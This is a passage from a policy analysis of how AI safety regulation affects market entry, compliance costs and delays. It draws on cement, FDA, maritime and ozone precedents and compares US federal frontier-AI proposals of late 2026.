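Ryan then simulated a market with two established firms and two possible newcomers. With the higher entry cost, all four firms competed 40% less often, and the price of cement rose from about $67 to $68 a ton. The largest firm's long-run profit rose by $33 million, or 6%. Its own permit would have cost an estimated $5 million to $10 million, so the firm gained from the law even though counting only compliance costs would have shown a loss.

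That gain is uncertain, and its 95% margin of error includes zero. The estimated rise in entry costs, about $41 million, is also oddly high, since industry sources put the extra certification at $5 million to $10 million. Delay and legal risk might explain the difference, or Ryan's estimate might include the effect of something else that discouraged construction in the 1990s. The simulation also leaves out the benefits of cleaner air.

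### When the FDA relaxed its rules

If strict rules keep new firms out of a market, more firms should enter when regulators loosen the rules. The FDA puts medical devices into three classes, with the strictest rules for Class III, and sometimes moves an established type of device to a lower class. Rogers compared the types the FDA moved with others it did not.

After a type of medical device moved from Class III to Class II, companies introduced about 2.8 new devices of that type a year, up from 0.5, and patents rose from 8 a year to 23. These figures come from *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a presentation by Fiedler, a health economist at Brookings. Newcomers supplied only about 30% of the additional devices, so most came from established companies.

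In the December 2025 version of the paper, Rogers reports that innovation rose most among smaller, less experienced firms. Both findings can be true, since small firms may have increased their output by a larger percentage from a lower starting level. The strict rules had also held back large firms, but not as much.

Rogers also found no increase in severe injuries or other serious incidents. These incidents became less common for mature technologies and for devices whose makers were more exposed to lawsuits. Rogers suggests that technical standards and the threat of being sued can replace review before sale. Fiedler is more cautious, calling the results on incidents "mixed" and "somewhat noisy" for devices that left Class III.

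The FDA had years of experience with these established devices, so the study supports relaxing a rule once a product is familiar more strongly than it supports letting a new kind of product skip review.

### Mid-sized firms can have the heaviest burden

The smallest firms don't always pay the most relative to their size. The economists Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic used job data to estimate what share of their wage bill American employers spend on following government rules. The share peaked at workplaces with around 500 employees.

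This would make sense if large employers spread their costs widely while the smallest escape many rules, either because the law exempts them or because inspectors rarely visit. A company that outgrows the exemptions takes on all the duties before it is big enough to handle them easily.

The state laws on frontier AI should create a similar pattern. A developer has no duties under them if it trains every model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue. A developer that trains a larger model has only reporting duties until its revenue passes $500 million, and then the full duties apply. Brookings counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among the five to eight companies covered in California.

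The laws protect start-ups more than mid-sized challengers. If the required testing, reporting and security cost $10 million a year, that would be 1.7% of revenue for a challenger earning $600 million and 0.03% for a competitor earning $30 billion. This puts the challenger at a disadvantage, though probably not a decisive one.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply regardless of a developer's revenue, and their penalties can be proportionally larger for small companies. The maximum fine is €15 million for developers with an annual turnover below €500 million, and 3% of turnover for those above it. For a developer with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum is 30% of a year's sales. Regulators can impose less, but cautious investors will still take the maximum into account.

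### Is it regulatory capture?

A law with a lower compute threshold covers more companies. In October 2026, David Sacks criticised a draft federal bill that would set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. He said Anthropic had written the bill, which would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies".

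Sacks is right that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations no longer marks the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed it in 2023, and one outside estimate puts Anthropic's Mythos about 100 times above it. A fixed threshold also gets cheaper to reach. The Future Society's 2023 estimates imply that a model at the threshold requires an investment of about €234 million and compliance costs of about €1 million. If the investment halved every two years, it would fall to about €15 million by 2031, and the same compliance costs would rise from 0.4% to 7% of it.

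"Most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration, because most start-ups build on other companies' models and never train a large one. A revenue threshold like those the states use would also protect small developers, regardless of the compute threshold.

Ryan's cement simulation shows that the largest firm in a market can profit from a rule it has to obey, so Sacks's wider charge of regulatory capture isn't absurd. Dario Amodei replied to the charge in October 2025 that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies earning less than $500 million, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among its most important customers. This answers the charge well for start-ups that buy Claude, but less well for those that might train a competing model.

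OpenAI's early opposition to SB 53 is also evidence against a simple account of regulatory capture, because a company that expected the bill to seriously harm its smaller competitors would have had less reason to oppose it.

A company's motives for supporting a law are hard to prove, and a company can support a good law for selfish reasons. It is more useful to ask whether the law costs its competitors more than it costs the company. The current state laws mostly don't, because they exempt the smallest competitors and impose modest costs on the rest. A federal law with a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and no revenue exemption might cost competitors more within a few years.

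### Staying just below a threshold

An exemption gives companies a reason to stay small enough to keep it, but the incentive is weak at the $500 million revenue threshold. The highest estimate of first-year paperwork costs under New York's RAISE Act is about $562,000. A company with a 20% profit margin would recover that with $2.8 million in extra sales, so hardly any growing company would turn customers away to avoid the paperwork. If the full duties cost $10 million, the same company would need $50 million in extra sales, which could make a slow-growing company hesitate to cross the threshold.

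The compute threshold is easier to avoid. A developer planning a training run of 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations could get under it by cutting the run by 2%, with little effect on the finished model. But competing at the frontier takes far more computing power, and the leading companies have not stopped at the threshold. Any avoidance is more likely among developers slightly behind them.

If developers were avoiding the 10²⁶ threshold, unusually many models would fall just below it. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because their estimates of training compute are so rough that they disagree about whether GPT-4.5 is above or below the threshold.

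Companies can also avoid a rule by changing how a product is classified. Yew and colleagues describe how seed producers responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops by altering plants with radiation and chemicals, which the legal definition did not cover. They suggest that AI companies might add a human reviewer to a system to argue that it isn't autonomous, or misuse the AI Act's exemptions for research and open-source models. By mid-2025 they had found little documented avoidance of the Act, though much of the Act did not yet apply.

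Strategies for avoiding a rule may themselves favour large firms, because a legal opinion on how to avoid it is another fixed cost that a large company can spread over more sales.

### Costs for firms that build on AI models

The frontier laws may still affect a start-up that falls outside them. Its model supplier can raise prices, delay a model or add filters that block some of the start-up's work. Customers and investors may also ask for safety documents similar to those the laws require. Brookings expects transparency reports and risk assessments to become normal in purchasing, fundraising and company takeovers. Some venture capital investors worry that this will raise costs for the companies they fund, while others see good governance as a sign of stability.

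The App Association (ACT), a trade group that opposes much of Europe's technology regulation, tried to measure these indirect costs by surveying more than 1,000 small technology firms in the EU, the UK and the US. Six in ten of the European firms reported delayed access to frontier models, and 58% of European developers blamed regulation for delays to their own products. So did 44% of American developers, which suggests that much of the problem isn't specific to Europe. The group blames privacy and competition laws as well as the AI Act, so its figures don't isolate the cost of safety rules.

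The group estimates that a 12-month delay costs a typical European firm $313,000 in savings from using AI, which is much too high. It multiplied the firm's yearly operating expenses of $1.75 million by the share of firms that save money with AI and the share that face delays, then adjusted for savings that don't depend on the delayed models. But it did not multiply by the size of the savings, which the firms themselves put at 8.9% of their costs. Doing so cuts the loss to about $28,000.

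The EU's high-risk rules affect small firms more directly, because they can apply to a company that hasn't trained its own model. The heaviest duties fall on the "provider", which is usually the company that sells the system under its own name. Yew and colleagues note that the Act allows some requirements to vary with the provider's size, but small companies are not exempt from the high-risk rules.

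In the Commission's 2021 study, the lowest estimate for the first-year cost of a new quality management system is €216,000 for a company with 50 employees and €264,400 for one with 100. The smaller company would therefore pay about 63% more per employee.

### Compliance compared with computing power

At the frontier, compliance is a small part of a newcomer's costs. By The Future Society's figures, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations requires nearly €2 billion in investment, plus €1.4 million for compliance. That extra amount is unlikely to deter investors, and even ten times as much would add less than 1%. Making compliance free would therefore bring in few new frontier developers.

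SB 53 also takes a small step towards lowering the larger barrier, access to computing power. It sets up a consortium, CalCompute, to explore publicly owned computing infrastructure for AI research. If California builds that infrastructure on a useful scale, it could help small research groups more than an exemption from paperwork does.

Delays threaten a small frontier developer more than paperwork does. If a government review holds up a new model for a month, OpenAI can keep selling its older ones. A start-up waiting to release its first model has nothing to sell but must still pay its staff and computing bills.

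For small companies that build high-risk applications, compliance may be the main barrier. Even the €216,000 that a 50-person company would spend on a quality management system is more than the €170,000 it cost to develop the product in the Commission's study.

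## Which rule designs limit delay and displacement?

Deadlines for the reviewer limit delay, and inspections at the point of entry limit displacement. Both have long records in other industries but are harder to apply to AI. Lawmakers could also widen permission in stages, impose a duty only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply, or agree on common rules with other countries. The main US proposals of late 2026 use some of these ideas, but their public summaries include no deadline for the reviewer.

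### Deadlines for the reviewer

By the early 1990s, the FDA often took about two years to approve a new drug, although the law gave it 180 days to decide. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let it charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money. In return, the agency agreed to target review times, now ten months for most standard applications and six for drugs that promise a major improvement. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by the Government Accountability Office.

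In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and co-authors estimated that this earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs took away at most 56,000. The second figure is deliberately high, because they attributed to the law all the harm from drugs that companies submitted under it and later withdrew for safety reasons. But it leaves out side effects of drugs that stayed on the market.

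A deadline can also make reviewers hurry. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, a 2008 paper by Daniel Carpenter and co-authors, found that FDA approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline, and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later. Their odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times those of other drugs. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8 and FDA staff disputed the data. A 2012 paper by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more withdrawals and severe warnings among drugs approved just before a deadline.

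Both teams could be right, because faster reviews may have prevented many more deaths than they caused even if reviewers rushed some decisions. Some of the gain came from extra staff rather than the deadline. In a 2003 study, Carpenter and colleagues found that the number of FDA reviewers affected approval times more than whether fees or taxes paid for them.

Frontier developers could easily afford such fees. If a government testing centre cost $60 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $12 million. If a month's delay cost a developer $83 million, the developer would recover its fee once the extra staff had shortened one review by five days.

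If the testing body is short of staff, a testing requirement either causes a queue or achieves little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's proposal for federal testing. The proposal relies on CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also assumes a new industry of private assessors. The institute suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than private ones, since there are only about five frontier labs.

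The law also has to specify what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. When the FDA misses its review target, the drug stays off the market. If AI models were instead approved automatically, an overloaded agency could let a dangerous one through without examining it. Keeping the model blocked is safer, but then the deadline protects developers only if the agency faces consequences for missing it, such as refunding the fee.

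### Inspection at the point of entry

Shipowners can register a vessel in a country with lax rules and still trade worldwide. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed in the Paris Memorandum to inspect foreign ships in their ports, whatever flag they flew. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and repeated detentions can lead to a ban from the region's ports. The authorities share their results and inspect ships more often if their flag has a poor record, so registering in a lax country can delay an owner's ships.

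*On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) examined 4,080 inspections by Swedish authorities and found that ships had 63% fewer reported defects at the next inspection. Accidents did not necessarily fall by as much, and some owners would have made the repairs anyway.

Port inspections miss ships that don't call at the ports. Many tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil, for example, sail past European coasts without stopping at a European port. Inspections also delay careful owners, although sorting ships by risk reduces that delay.

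Customers use a hosted model through its developer's servers, so a regulator can order the developer to fix the model or stop serving the country. The developer has no such control over copies that others have downloaded. Governments could still regulate the cloud companies that host those copies and the businesses that build them into products. That would cover much of their commercial use, but not a person who runs a copy on private hardware.

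Entry controls on open-weight models would therefore do more to protect regulated developers from cheap competition than to stop someone from getting help with a weapon. They could also raise costs for the many American start-ups that already use Chinese models.

### Permission in stages

A regulator can also let a product reach a few users before the evidence is complete, then relax supervision as the record grows. Utah began testing this approach on October 5, 2026, with an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly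 sample.

The steps depend on the number of patients, so a popular service completes them sooner. The company can also earn money while it gathers evidence, which matters most to a start-up with no other product. The pilot is too new to have shown whether the AI prescribes safely.

Early use would leave some risks undetected even if it went perfectly. If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. After 500 patients without serious harm, that upper limit drops to 0.6%. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of appearing among the first 500.

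That may be acceptable for acne cream, but it wouldn't be for a model that might help one user in ten million make a pathogen. For such a model, each stage would have to depend on test results and on who gets access, not on a period without incidents among ordinary customers. Staging also requires being able to withdraw the model, which isn't possible after an open-weight release.

### Duties that wait for automation

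AI may make compliance cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, propose "automatability triggers", which would delay a duty until AI can do most of the work of complying with it.

Their example is a law against exporting certain models' weights without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing power to train and that make it much easier for a novice to engineer a pathogen. Testing for this ability now relies heavily on human experts, whom a small company may struggle to afford. The law would therefore take effect one month after the commerce secretary found that an automated test was available to every regulated company for at most $10,000 per model. The test could wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless models and miss at most 1% of dangerous ones. All these numbers are placeholders for lawmakers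 to change.

This trigger would cap the cost for every company, whereas a size threshold spares small companies and leaves the cost unchanged for the rest. The trigger would also give software firms a reason to develop the test, because they would know a market for it was coming.

Compliance costs can fall quickly, as they did for Anthropic's screening of dangerous requests. O'Keefe and Frazier cite President Obama's Clean Power Plan, whose expected costs dropped as renewable energy got cheaper.

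They expect other costs to remain. Some tests need people to attack the model, and guarding a data centre is physical work. Automation also cannot shorten a fixed waiting period, such as a six-month ban on distributing a new model's weights. Since a month's delay can cost far more than a year's paperwork, most of the burden could remain even if automation removed most of the forms.

The accuracy condition might also be very hard to meet. To be 95% confident that a test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, an agency would need to run it on about 300 such models without a single miss. Nobody has 300 independently built models that can help a novice engineer a pathogen, and creating them would be dangerous. O'Keefe and Frazier warn that someone could use the test to train a model to engineer pathogens.

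The main drawback of the proposal is that dangerous models may arrive before the tool that activates the law. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this and say the choice depends on whether lawmakers worry more about acting too early or too late. Lawmakers could limit the danger by setting a date when the law takes effect even if the tool isn't ready, but companies would then lose the guarantee that compliance will be cheap.

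### Agreement between countries

If every country with a frontier developer adopted the same rule, customers could not escape it by switching to a foreign product. A partial agreement may achieve much less. Suppose 60% of the use that domestic developers lose under a rule would go to foreign developers, and an agreement covers three-quarters of those foreign developers' capacity. The share going to developers outside the agreement might fall to 15%, but only if they could not expand. If they did expand, as Bitcoin miners did after China's ban, it might return to 60%.

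The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, addressed displacement by barring members from trading those chemicals with countries that had not joined. A fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol.

Scientists could also check compliance without relying on governments' reports. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had risen since 2012 even though reported production was close to zero. Other researchers traced roughly half or more of the rise to eastern China, and global emissions then fell again.

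Satellites can find large data centres, but they can't show what the chips inside are computing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, and developers would keep records of how they trained the model. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and test whether the recorded training could have produced the saved weights. Governments would also track sales of advanced chips to prevent anyone from secretly building a large stock.

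The method would help enforce a limit on training, but it would need the cooperation of chip makers and access to sensitive facilities. Negotiating that access could take years, and governments would worry about espionage. The method would not be enough to enforce a rule about how a company uses a finished model, because the same data centre can serve customers in the morning and run AI researchers in the afternoon.

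### The federal proposals of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Dario Amodei set out a separate plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

| Proposal | Who it covers | Power to block | Limit on review time | Main risk of delay or displacement |
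|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for the biggest spenders in the July version | Yes, for dangerous models | None reported | A queue for private assessors |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Yes; release needs approval | None reported | Long waits before release, and more internal use |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier developers | Yes, including models that fail federal standards | None reported | Slower research and releases than at foreign rivals |
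| Amodei's plan | Frontier labs | Yes, for risky training | None reported; sets a minimum wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before some internal use | Foreign rivals catch up during the wait |

None of these was law as of December 4, 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not formally sponsored the new version so far. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill would normally still need President Trump's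 signature.

**The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Private "independent verification organisations" would assess developers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, the July version covered developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with further duties for those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Obernolte's office, argues that tying the duties to research spending spares smaller companies. Basing duties on spending would also cover a well-funded lab before it had earned much.

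The July version's penalties were much heavier than the states'. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a developer's work in an emergency. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined catastrophic risk to cover developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, so the law would still cover the risk from a model kept inside the company.

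The July bill's weak point was how long it would take to set up the assessors. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that a market for assessors would take years to establish, while the bill would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk immediately. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, but it still relies on the assessors. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that one line of the July bill created the office in charge. That office would have to license assessors, write their conflict-of-interest rules and define a "substantial modification" of a model. Until it did, developers would not know exactly what to prepare. Demand for auditors is already rising because the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external ones by December 31.

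**The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Written rules could reduce the uncertainty developers now face, but a licensing system without a deadline could cause delays like those at the FDA before 1992. The bill also relies on private verifiers, so a shortage of them could delay a release even if the government worked quickly. If approval applied only to release, developers would have a stronger reason to use their best models internally while they wait for approval.

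**The SAFE AI Act** would reduce that incentive by requiring tests before internal as well as external deployment. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and could prepare while a model was still in training, which might shorten reviews. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers could slow American research as well as sales, so a foreign developer could catch up more than it would from a delayed launch.

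Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. The lead time gives companies and the regulator time to prepare, but the technology would change a great deal before the rules applied. The sponsors also want states to be free to go further. Jacobs calls the draft "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Developers might therefore have to meet several sets of rules.

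**Amodei's plan** includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs and government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This rule sets a minimum wait, whereas the FDA's deadline sets a maximum. The wait would be predictable and need no queue, but the lab would have to complete it even if every test finished in a week.

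Since the wait applies to AI research, a lab could still sell the new model in the meantime, once it had passed any other checks. Customers would then have no reason to switch, so this wait is less likely to cause displacement than an equally long delay before release. The lab would lose research time and some of the lead over foreign labs. Regulators would have to define "much stronger" and check that researchers were not quietly using the model, which is one reason to have evaluators inside the lab.

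Anthropic's own draft bill leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Hashim argues that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.
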